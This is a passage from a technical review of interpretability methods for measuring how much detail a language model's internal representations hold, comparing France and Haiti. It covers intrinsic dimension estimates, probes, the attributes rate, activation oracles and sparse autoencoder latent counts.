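| 100 | 100 | 23% | A mixture |
| 156 | 64 | 51% | End of the transition |
| 2,600 | 4 | 98% | Differences between words |

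The original comparison therefore measured the differences between thousands of words for nouns, but mostly the variation within each word for prepositions. The preposition measurement was not entirely within-word because in real text a few prepositions are far more common than the rest, and a rare one may not have 128 samples. The matched comparison measured variation within words for both classes. Prepositions may have come out higher because words like "of" and "in" occur in almost any kind of sentence.

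To test the formula, Osman and colleagues made eleven samples of 10,000 activations each. The number of different nouns in a sample ranged from one to 10,000. They estimated each sample's dimension at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512. Plotted against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and rose where the formula predicted. The rise came at the same point in seven other models, with MLE in place of GRIDE, and with a mixture of parts of speech.

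Osman and colleagues also checked the clustering that the formula depends on. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a word's m − 1 nearest neighbours were the same word. In the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the samples with the largest number of different nouns, which is still far above chance. Samples near the transition showed a second, sharp peak in dimension in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to the estimate switching from one quantity to the other, rather than to a stage in the model's processing.

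Above the transition, more nouns gave a higher dimension, up to a ceiling. With k = 512, samples of 2,500 and 5,000 nouns had almost the same dimension. Below the transition, fewer nouns gave a higher dimension. Osman and colleagues attribute this to each remaining noun having more samples, which fill its cloud more densely. This is the sample-size effect again, now in a real model.

Recording activations only at the words "France" and "Haiti" avoids the problem of different words, since each cloud then contains a single name. But the same reasoning applies to any kind of cluster. Suppose 10,000 sentences about France fall into 200 tight clusters by topic, with 50 sentences each, and 10,000 about Haiti fall into 20 clusters of 500. With k = 128, the estimate for France would reflect differences between topics, while the estimate for Haiti would reflect variation within a topic, even though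 the number of sentences is the same. Osman and colleagues raise the similar possibility that technical texts form a tighter cluster than general ones.

Repeating the estimate at many scales would help reveal this, because the two curves would change at different values of k. The original problem still fully applies to broader concepts. For example, a sample of city names could easily contain thousands of different words, while a sample of virtues could contain only a few dozen.

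### A network cannot raise the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, which applies even to perfectly matched samples. They define the dimension at a point x by the share of the data that lies within a small distance r of it. On a surface, this share shrinks like r², and in d dimensions like r to the power d. In symbols, the pointwise dimension is

d(x) = limit, as r shrinks to 0, of log(share of the data within r of x) / log r

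A function f is Lipschitz if, for some number L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Every point within r of x then lands within L·r of f(x), so the share of the mapped data within L·r of f(x) is at least as large as the share of the original data within r of x. If the original share shrinks like r to the power d as r approaches zero, the new share can't shrink faster, because the constant L doesn't affect the exponent. The dimension can therefore stay the same or fall, as when f flattens a surface into a line, but it can't rise.

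Nearly all the components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including multiplication by weights, common activation functions and normalisation. The attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz as long as its inputs are bounded. The true dimension therefore can't increase from one layer to the next.

Yet Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in several image networks. Mixing image categories might have distorted the estimates, since each category could lie on its own surface with its own dimension. So they also estimated the dimension separately for seven ImageNet categories, with 500 images in each, and the estimates still rose.

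Researchers had known for years that the estimates are too low, but they defended comparing layers by arguing that a lower bound can still show where dimension rises and falls. The theorem rules out that defence for the rising part of the curve, because estimates that were always too low in the same way would stay level or fall whenever the true dimension did.

For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt produces one activation at a given position, and a set of points that can be numbered this way has dimension zero, however they are arranged. By this definition, the clouds for France and Haiti have the same dimension. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this argument to images, because a photograph records light that varies continuously.

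### Geometry at a finite scale

One could reply that the limit as r shrinks to zero is of no interest. Whatever that limit is, an estimate can usefully describe the shape of a sample of 10,000 activations at the distances between its points.

The reply explains how estimates can rise without contradicting the theorem. If 1,000 points are scattered at random over a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically about a millimetre apart. That is a hundred times the width of the strip, so the estimate is close to 1. A layer that makes the strip 100,000 times wider turns it into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension was already 2, and the stretching is Lipschitz. Multiplying all the coordinates by the same number would leave the estimate unchanged, but stretching one of them can raise it by widening a dimension that was too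 narrow to affect it before.

Schulte and Rügamer think the estimates reflect something real, because the pattern is similar in models with different designs. They found that the estimates rise in the early layers of the language models because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. In the earlier example, the 64th neighbour was at a distance of 10 and the 128th at 10.7, for a dimension of about 10. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 20.7, the estimate doubles to about 20. A likely cause is that the activations move further from the origin as they pass through the layers, which increases the distances between them. But if every distance grew by the same factor, the estimates wouldn't change, so the shape of the cloud must change as well. The number of coordinates can't explain the rise, since it is the same at every layer,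 and neither can average cosine similarity, which hardly changes between layers.

The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly variance is spread, called von Neumann entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal component. The entropy is then

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy S is log 10 for ten directions with equal variance. For the invented activation of eleven numbers, it is 0.51, the same as for 1.7 equal directions. Like the participation ratio, entropy depends mainly on the most prominent features. It rose and fell across the layers of language models, image networks and vision transformers in much the same way as the estimated dimension.

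This resemblance makes the finite-scale reply a weaker defence of using dimension to measure richness. If the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread, they may also miss features with little variance. The evidence isn't conclusive, since two curves can have a similar shape for different reasons, and the estimators use only nearby points while entropy uses all of them. Cheng and colleagues also report that measures based on straight directions gave weaker results in their brain study, so the two kinds of measure aren't interchangeable.

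The reply also means that the same activations can have several dimensions, each correct at its own scale. The results of Osman and colleagues fit this finite-scale interpretation very well, because the estimates changed exactly where the scale and the sample implied they should. A statement that France's activations have a higher dimension than Haiti's is therefore incomplete without the scale and the number of samples.

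Even a complete statement of this kind would not describe how much detail the activations preserve. The invented activation preserves eleven separate facts, but each of its numbers can take only two values, so it has only 2,048 possible forms. Its true dimension is therefore 0, and its participation ratio is 1.2. Eleven random numbers of equal variance, unrelated to the text, would have a true dimension and a participation ratio of 11.

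## How many attributes can be read out of a concept's representation

Eleven random numbers can have a higher dimension than eleven facts, so an investigator interested in detail might try to recover the facts themselves instead of measuring dimension. If a method can extract Haiti's capital, currency and official languages from the activation at "Haiti", the activation preserves at least those three attributes. But the count depends on which attributes the investigator looks for, and some methods can supply attributes that the model never computed.

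### Counting related words

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a measure called the attributes rate. They were studying how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", and used the largest GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of the subject's name. Both models process text from left to right, so this is the only token of the name whose activation can draw on the whole name.
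2. Apply the projection that the model uses after its final layer to predict the next token. This gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Take the 50 tokens with the highest scores.
4. Calculate what share of the 50 appear in a reference list of words related to the subject.

To make each subject's reference list, Geva and colleagues retrieved 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia and kept those that contained the subject's exact name, about 55 on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and very short tokens. The lists averaged about 1,100 tokens.

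For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate doesn't reliably separate the first two from the last two, because a single paragraph about a state visit could put "Bangkok" on Sukarno's list.

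At the start of the model, the rate for the average of a name's token vectors was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. It rose with depth to almost 50% in the upper layers. Part of the rise could be an artefact, since the projection is designed for the final layer and works less well in early ones. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise, because the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

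They also tested where the related words come from. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive MLPs early in GPT-2 lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling ten attention parts lowered it by less than 30%. This suggests that the model adds most of the related words from knowledge stored in its MLPs, rather than from the rest of the sentence. Unlike the spread of a cloud, the attributes rate can therefore detect what a model has learned about Haiti even when the sentence contains no information about the country.

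But 50 tokens is a small sample of what an activation may contain. Geva and colleagues looked at cases in which a later attention sublayer supplied the correct answer, such as "Apple" for Beats Music. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's activation, so the top 50 can leave out the attribute that the model goes on to name. Projections onto the vocabulary also show only single tokens, as Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, so "Port-au-Prince" could appear only in pieces.

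### Longer lists give higher scores

The measured rate depends on how much text the reference list is made from. Suppose the measure used ten tokens instead of 50, and the top ten for Haiti were "Haitian", "Caribbean", "French", "island", "earthquake", "Creole", "sugar", "Museum", "Senate" and "Friday". If a reference list made from five paragraphs contains only the first five, the rate is 50%. If a list made from fifty paragraphs also contains "Creole", "sugar", "Museum" and "Senate", the rate rises to 90%, although the activation is the same. "Creole" and "sugar" are real attributes that the short list missed, but "Museum" and "Senate" would turn up in any long collection of texts about a country.

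Adding words to the list can never lower the rate, because the number of tokens to check stays fixed. Even random tokens would score higher against a longer list, since a list of 1,100 tokens contains about 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary and a list of 5,000 contains 10%. Longer lists therefore favour well-documented subjects. A search easily finds 100 paragraphs that mention France, but may find only three that mention a small Haitian town. To compare France and Haiti fairly, one would cut both lists to the same length. One could also score the top tokens for each country against the other's list to see how many matches come from words that fit any country.

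Rates from different studies are not comparable either. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, measured the rate in LLaMA-7B and ten versions of it that other developers had trained further to follow instructions. They searched for 500 excerpts per subject instead of 100, which should have raised the rate, but it peaked at only about 30%. They suggest the difference comes from the Wikipedia excerpts and the prompts, but they couldn't check this because the original lists were not public. All ten tuned versions had a higher rate than LLaMA-7B, but some were no more consistent than it was when asked for the same fact in different words.

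In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız evaluated a version of the rate as a measure of knowledge. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on texts from different fields, then tested each copy on the vocabulary of AI research. Their own test, in which a model completes sentences with technical terms, had a correlation of 0.97 with a reference test written by Claude Sonnet 4. The attributes rate in the last layer showed no correlation with it. This is some evidence against the measure, but the experiment compared whole fields rather than single subjects, and the last layer may be the wrong layer to measure, since the rate fell after layer 25 in the LLaMA models that Fierro and colleagues studied.

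### Predicting how much a model knows

Another approach is to train a probe to predict how many questions about a subject the model will answer correctly. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, call their version KEEN, short for Knowledge Estimation of ENtities. They gave each model the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name, and recorded the activations at the name's last token in three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 across subjects and averaged the three layers into one vector, z. The predicted accuracy is

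σ(θ · z)

where θ contains one learned weight for each coordinate, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Gottesman and Geva measured the true accuracies by asking the models about five questions on each of 3,472 subjects, such as where George Washington was born. They trained the probe on 65% of the subjects and tested it on others. In six models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. They also predicted the share of correct claims in each of the short biographies that two of the models had written for an existing dataset, with a correlation between 0.66 and 0.77. The predictions of a probe trained only on the questions still had a correlation of about 0.6 with the accuracy of the biographies.

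KEEN might simply detect how famous a subject is. The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy on the questions at only 0.25 to 0.32. These figures somewhat understate the link with fame, because a few pages get far more visits than the rest, which weakens an ordinary correlation. On a logarithmic scale, page visits almost matched KEEN for one model's biographies (0.65 against 0.66), but KEEN did better in the other cases.

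A correlation of 0.68 means that the probe accounts for about 46% of the variance in accuracy. Some of the remaining variance is noise that no probe could predict. For example, a model with a 50% chance of answering each of five questions correctly has a 37.5% chance of getting either at most one or at least four right.

Gottesman and Geva then changed a model's knowledge by training Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18, although they had trained the KEEN probe before changing the model.

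This training also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but their KEEN scores hardly moved. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 subjects with this pattern. Average accuracy on them had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. They then took activations from a middle layer of the altered model and inserted them near the end of the original model, which skipped most of the altered later layers. Accuracy returned to within 0.03 of its original level. In these cases the activations still contained the facts, but the later layers had stopped turning them into answers. A measure based on activations can therefore detect detail that questioning the model would miss.

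KEEN doesn't show which facts a model has learned, and its predictions may not depend on facts about the individual subject. In one variant, the probe used vocabulary scores instead of activations. High scores for tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, and the models were indeed more accurate than average on politicians, football clubs and films. A probe could do fairly well by detecting the kind of subject and predicting the usual accuracy for that kind. Testing KEEN only on countries would show whether it can also predict differences in accuracy between subjects of the same kind, such as France and Haiti.

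### Attributes that people list

Testing which attributes a representation preserves requires a list of attributes. Psychologists have collected attributes such as "has fur" and "is edible" by asking people to list the properties of everyday things. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) started from a classic collection that covers 541 concepts.

People tend to leave out properties that seem too obvious to mention. In this collection, teeth are listed for tigers but not for cats, so a probe that correctly detected teeth in the representation of a cat would be marked wrong. To fill the gaps, Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each of 278 attributes applied to each of 1,854 objects. In a check on ten attributes, its labels matched 94% to 100% of the properties that people had listed. The number of objects labelled as dangerous rose from 121 to 299, and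 the number labelled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335. The labels are now more complete, but they depend heavily on another model's judgement.

For each object, they averaged a model's activations over several photographs or, for language models that use context, over ten sentences. They then trained one linear probe per attribute and tested it on objects outside the training set. They measured each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and subtracted the score expected from guessing. If an attribute applies to 18% of objects, saying "yes" at random 18% of the time gives an F1 of about 18%.

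| Model | Training data | F1 above chance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | None | 15.4 |
| GloVe, one fixed vector per word | Text | 39.1 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 50.1 |

The most surprising result is that models trained only on images, such as Swin-V2, performed about as well as language models even on attributes about an object's function or general knowledge of it.

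A possible explanation is that many attributes follow from an object's broad category. Everything that tastes sweet is a food, and everything that eats grass is an animal. A probe for "tastes sweet" may have learned to detect food, which is visible in a photograph. In line with this, probes did better on attributes whose objects mostly belong to a single category, with a correlation between 0.41 and 0.59 for the trained models.

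Counting attributes with probes can overstate how many a model represents when those attributes tend to occur together. Suppose a model's representation of "horse" preserved only that it is a large grazing mammal. Probes could still correctly predict that it has fur, a tail and four legs, and that it eats grass, so the investigator would count four attributes where the model makes one distinction. A more informative test would train and test the probes only on large grazing mammals, to see whether they can still distinguish the ones people ride. Similarly, a probe for "speaks French" should have to distinguish Haiti from Jamaica, not just from Japan.

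### How a probe can create detail

A probe can also predict an attribute that the model never computed. Bronzini and colleagues note that when researchers train a probe directly on an attribute, it is hard to tell whether the probe has decoded the information or learned the task itself.

A probe can score well by memorising labels, so it has to be tested on countries that were not in its training set. A linear probe on a layer with 4,000 dimensions can usually fit any labels for 193 countries, even labels assigned by coin toss. But many probing studies test on new sentences that contain the same words as the training sentences. If "France" is labelled "European" in both sets, the probe can get the answer right by memorising the label that goes with the word.

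Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. The investigator assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to anything the model knows, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a small one scores 95% and 70%. The small probe's result is better evidence about the model, because its selectivity is 25 points and the large probe's is only 5.

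Oneata and colleagues also use "selectivity", but they mean F1 minus the score expected from guessing. They did not train probes on random labels, though memorising would have helped little because the test objects were new.

A probe can also perform calculations of its own, and testing it on new objects does not prevent this. In the experiments with known features, the hard feature was the parity of four inputs. If an activation merely stores the four inputs, a large enough probe can learn to calculate their parity and will get it right on new examples, even if the model never calculates it. Similarly, from the first layer onwards, the activation at "Haiti" contains enough information to identify the name. A probe that already contained every fact about every country could identify the name and look up the rest. It would recover all the attributes of both France and Haiti from any layer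 of any model, so both countries would absurdly get a perfect score for detail.

Researchers usually use linear probes to avoid this. However, linear probes can miss features that a model stores in superposition, and they still get some credit for information already in the input. Probing an untrained network helps to estimate that credit. The untrained SigLIP scored 15.4 points above chance because random weights still preserve some information about colours and shapes, so about 35 of the trained model's 50 points are due to its training. Similarly, an untrained language model would still give "France" and "Haiti" different activations.

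### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Probes can reach the same final accuracy on two representations even if the information is much easier to extract from one of them. Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020, measures this difference. It is the number of bits that a sender who has both the activations and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

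In one version, the sender transmits the yes-or-no labels in blocks, starting with a small block at one bit per label. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

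Suppose an investigator has 64 sentences about France and the same 64 with Haiti in place of France, and labels each sentence by whether it concerns politics. For simplicity, assume the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Sentences | Probability of correct label, France | Bits, France | Probability of correct label, Haiti | Bits, Haiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
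| 1–8 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 17–32 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 33–64 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 16.1 | | 30.2 |

By the last block, the probe does equally well for both countries, so comparing final accuracy would show no difference. But encoding the labels takes almost twice as many bits for Haiti, because the probe needed more examples to find the distinction. Without a probe, encoding them would take 64 bits. Memorising random labels doesn't reduce the number of bits, since memorising one block doesn't help the probe predict the next.

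Description length works well for comparing France and Haiti if both have the same number of sentences and the same mix of labels. The investigator would still have to choose which distinctions to test and add up the results. The total also leaves out any information already in the probe before the first block, which is a large omission if the probe is a language model.

### Descriptions in words

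Some researchers now train language models to take activations as input and describe them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study. They give it a prompt containing placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is this person's favorite food?", and add the recorded activations to the copy's own activations at the placeholders. In some of the roughly one million training examples, the copy answers questions about a text that it can't see. In others, it predicts the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

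An investigator can ask such an oracle anything about Haiti without first choosing a list of attributes. But the oracle is very close to the absurd probe that already contains every fact. It could identify the name "Haiti" from the activation and answer "Port-au-Prince" from facts it already stores, regardless of what else the activation contains.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food and a favourite board game, and trained models on 500 texts about each person. The oracle was trained on the original model, without these texts, so it could not have learned the attributes in training. It then received only the activations for "My name is" followed by the person's name. In the open models, its answers were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they were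 right 35% of the time.

The oracles therefore recover some knowledge that is absent from the input text, but they miss most of it. When asked directly, the models that had learned about these people answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. The activations themselves may be partly responsible for the oracles' misses. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests they had not learned the facts robustly. On a similar dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

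If an oracle's description omits an attribute, that is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and separates what an activation represents from what an oracle can express. If an oracle was trained on many texts about France and few about Haiti, it might describe France in more detail even if the model under study represented both equally well.

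Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles also often guess wrongly, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too vague to check.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether several methods of describing activations in words omit or invent information. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each of 1,560 short texts and prepared two questions about each text, one about its gist and one about a detail. For a text saying that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on March 9, 2002, the description "An award ceremony was held" would convey the gist but omit the host and date. A description that named a different host would contain an invention.

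Zhao and colleagues' own method turns the activation into a text without seeing any question. A separate model then answers the questions from that text alone, so a reader can check what the method recovered before any question is answered. To improve the texts, they generated eight candidates for each activation and trained the method to prefer those that preserved the original's gist, details, and names and numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score for details from 0.50 to 0.62 out of 1. The best earlier method scored 0.53, and Activation Oracles scored 0.47. On clinical summaries, a kind of text outside the training set, the new method also invented patients' names far less often than methods trained to answer questions directly.

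These gains may be smaller than they look, because the model that graded the answers had also chosen which candidates to reward during training. The texts were also longer and more repetitive after the extra training. In 28% of them, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with under 1% before. Even if the score of 0.62 is accurate, the method loses or distorts many details of texts no longer than 64 tokens.

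Another way to check a description is with a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Zhao and colleagues note that the second model may succeed using only the gist of the description, or a private code that the two models developed during training. A successful reconstruction therefore doesn't confirm each claim in the description.

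The scores in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also measure how well a method recovers the text the model has just processed. For the sentence about the flood, a perfect score would mean recovering the two bridges and northern Haiti. It would not show whether the model associates Haiti with Creole or with the revolution of 1791. The experiment with invented people comes closer to testing this kind of knowledge, and researchers could adapt it to measure detail. They could teach a model twenty facts about one invented country and five about another, using the same number of texts for each, and check whether an oracle recovers more about the first.

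## How many sparse autoencoder latents a concept uses

An investigator who doesn't want to list a concept's attributes by hand can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. Many of an SAE's latents respond to recognisable topics, so one could count the latents for France and for Haiti, and treat the difference as a difference in how much detail the model represents. But the count also depends on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and San Francisco had one latent in the smallest and eleven in the largest.

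### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates how active each latent is for a given activation x. The activity fᵢ(x) of latent i is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus an offset, or zero if that sum is negative. The decoder multiplies each latent's vector dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, along with one fixed vector, to get the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average, over a very large number of activations, of

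‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that rises with the total activity of the latents. The penalty includes the length of each latent's vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by combining tiny activities with very long vectors. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. Many newer SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k most active latents for each input.

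Suppose the activation for a sentence about French wine contains a France component and a wine component, each of length 10 and at right angles to the other. Rebuilding it exactly from one latent for France and one for wine takes a total activity of 20, so the penalty is 5 × 20 = 100. A single latent for French wine, with a direction halfway between the two, can rebuild it with an activity of 14.1, for a penalty of 71. The penalty therefore favours the specific latent, although the model's activation is the same either way.

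An SAE has a limited number of latents, so a latent for French wine also takes a place that could go to something else. If French wine comes up twenty times as often as Haitian coffee, a latent for the wine reduces the total loss twenty times as much as one for the coffee. The SAE is therefore likely to learn the wine latent first, even if the model represents the two drinks equally well.

### Frequency and the size of the dictionary

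Templeton and colleagues measured this effect of frequency in SAEs of three sizes. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that ended with its name and took the five most active latents at the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A latent described as responding to "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a latent for Feynman, but it would just have passed if the description had said "especially" instead of "such as".

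Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one was similar in all four categories, and it was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. (A latent counts as dead if it is never active in a sample of ten million tokens.)

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Concepts with an even chance of a latent occur about once in | Latents for San Francisco |
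|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens | 11 |

By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

The rule would greatly distort a comparison of France with Haiti. Suppose a model represents the same 1,000 subtopics for each country, from cuisine to tax law, in equal detail. In the SAE's training text, France comes up once in 10,000 tokens and Haiti once in 500,000. For both countries, the second most common subtopic comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If every subtopic above the threshold gets a latent, the largest SAE has 160 latents for France and 3 for Haiti, and the smallest has 13 for France and none for Haiti, even though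 the model represents both countries in equal detail.

In this example, the number of latents the concept uses grows roughly in proportion to the number of live latents in the dictionary. The San Francisco count grew similarly, from 1 to 11 as the number of live latents rose about twelvefold, but one city is not much evidence.

Training an SAE on equal amounts of text about each country could remove part of the problem. The frequency of a concept in the model's own training text would still matter, but it could cause a real difference in detail. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two influences because they trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the model's.

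"Scaling Monosemanticity" also looked for latents for London's boroughs. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The researchers conclude that the model has many more features than they found, and that larger SAEs might find them.

A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. A borough may have no latent of its own because it is too rare or because the SAE describes it with several broader latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The search could also have missed a latent that was only the sixth most active. Finally, the reconstructions left out up to 35% of the variance in the activations, which could include information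 about boroughs.

### Two ways to count

To count the latents whose descriptions fit a concept, someone has to decide where the concept ends. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds strongly to the bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Two recent papers replace this judgement with a formula.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, calculate an effective number of latents. They average each latent's activity over all inputs labelled with a concept, then divide by the total to get the latent's share B. The effective number is

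exp(−Σ B log B)

The effective number of latents is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. If n latents have equal shares, it equals n. If three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04, and the effective number is about 2.8.

Yang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-2 that had learned six facts about each of 1,000 invented people, such as their birth city and employer. They treated each kind of fact as a concept and used questions about the facts as inputs. In an ordinary SAE with 10,000 latents, the effective number of latents per concept ranged from hundreds to thousands, depending on the layer.

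These values are surprisingly high for something as simple as "this question asks for a birth city". One reason is that many weak latents add up. If one latent accounts for half of the activity and 500 others account for a thousandth each, the effective number is 45. Another reason is that the formula includes every latent active on the questions, even if it is unrelated to birth cities. A latent for people's names would count towards all six concepts. For France and Haiti, latents for grammar or sentence length would also count, and a more varied set of sentences would raise the result.

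The SAE may also not have been very sparse. Yang and colleagues write in their main text that they trained the ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty, but in their appendix they describe a first stage that minimized only reconstruction error. If the appendix is right, nothing in the training encouraged the SAE to use few latents.

Their method adds a second stage of training, which reserves one latent for each of the six concepts and rewards the SAE for activating the right one. The effective number then fell to about 1 from the middle layers onwards. This isn't fully comparable with the earlier result, because their formula covers only the six reserved latents, so the effective number could not have exceeded 6. The reserved latents could also be used to change the model's answers. When the researchers added the vector for "university" to the activation for a question about someone's birth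 date, the model gave the person's university instead. Swaps of this kind succeeded 85% of the time in the best layer. The model was the same throughout, so a concept that one kind of SAE spread over hundreds of latents could be controlled with a single latent in another.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) measures how many latents are needed to detect a concept. It ranks latents by how much larger their share of the total activity is for the concept than for other concepts, then trains linear probes on the top-ranked latents. The count is the smallest number of top latents whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the latents. For example, if the full probe is right 98% of the time, the smaller one has to be right at least 93.1% of the time. To save time, the method finds this number with a binary search, which assumes that adding latents never makes a probe worse. The search stops at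 64 latents, so a count of 64 can mean that even 64 were not enough.

Baker applied this to the image generator SDXL-Turbo, using 20 kinds of object, such as horses and towers. The probes had to distinguish small image patches that showed the object from patches that did not. Suppressing the selected latents, at a strength set automatically, stopped a classifier from recognising the object in 68% of images on average. The classifier still recognised the other objects 99% of the time. The selected latents therefore affect what the model produces, but suppressing them does not always remove the object.

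The result depends on how common the concept is among the examples. If an object covers only 5% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time and passes the test with any single latent. For France and Haiti, each country's probe would use equal numbers of sentences about that country and about other things.

The two formulas also measure different things, and neither directly measures detail. Suppose the latent with a share of 0.5 is a general one for France, active in every sentence about the country, and the two with shares of 0.25 are for Paris and French politics. The effective number is 2.8. Baker's method gives a count of 1, because the general latent is enough by itself to detect France, and it would still give 1 if there were fifty latents for different aspects of France.

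### Splitting

The growth of the San Francisco count from 1 to 2 to 11 is an example of splitting, in which several latents with similar directions and more specific meanings replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Some new latents do not come from splitting. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

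The number of latents also depends on how the SAE divides up the concept. Suppose a model's activations for sentences about France vary across five regions and four topics. An SAE can describe all 20 combinations with 9 latents, one per region and one per topic, with two active at a time. It could instead use 20 latents, one per combination, so that only one has to be active at a time. The model makes the same distinctions in both cases. Which version the SAE learns depends on its size, the strength of its sparsity constraint and how often each combination occurs.

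### Absorption

A specific latent can also replace a general latent on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for female names such as Mary, Lily and Jane. If the SAE also has a latent for Lily, it can activate fewer latents by including "female name" in the Lily latent's direction, since Lily is always a female name. The general latent then represents female names except Lily.

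*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives figures for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for the prefix "a" was active for 96% of the test cases that began with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active for only 24% of them. A new latent for "ab" covered 87%, and its direction included part of the direction for "a". The larger SAE's "a" latent had similar gaps for "ap" and "as", which also had new latents, but it was still active for every test case that began with "ah".

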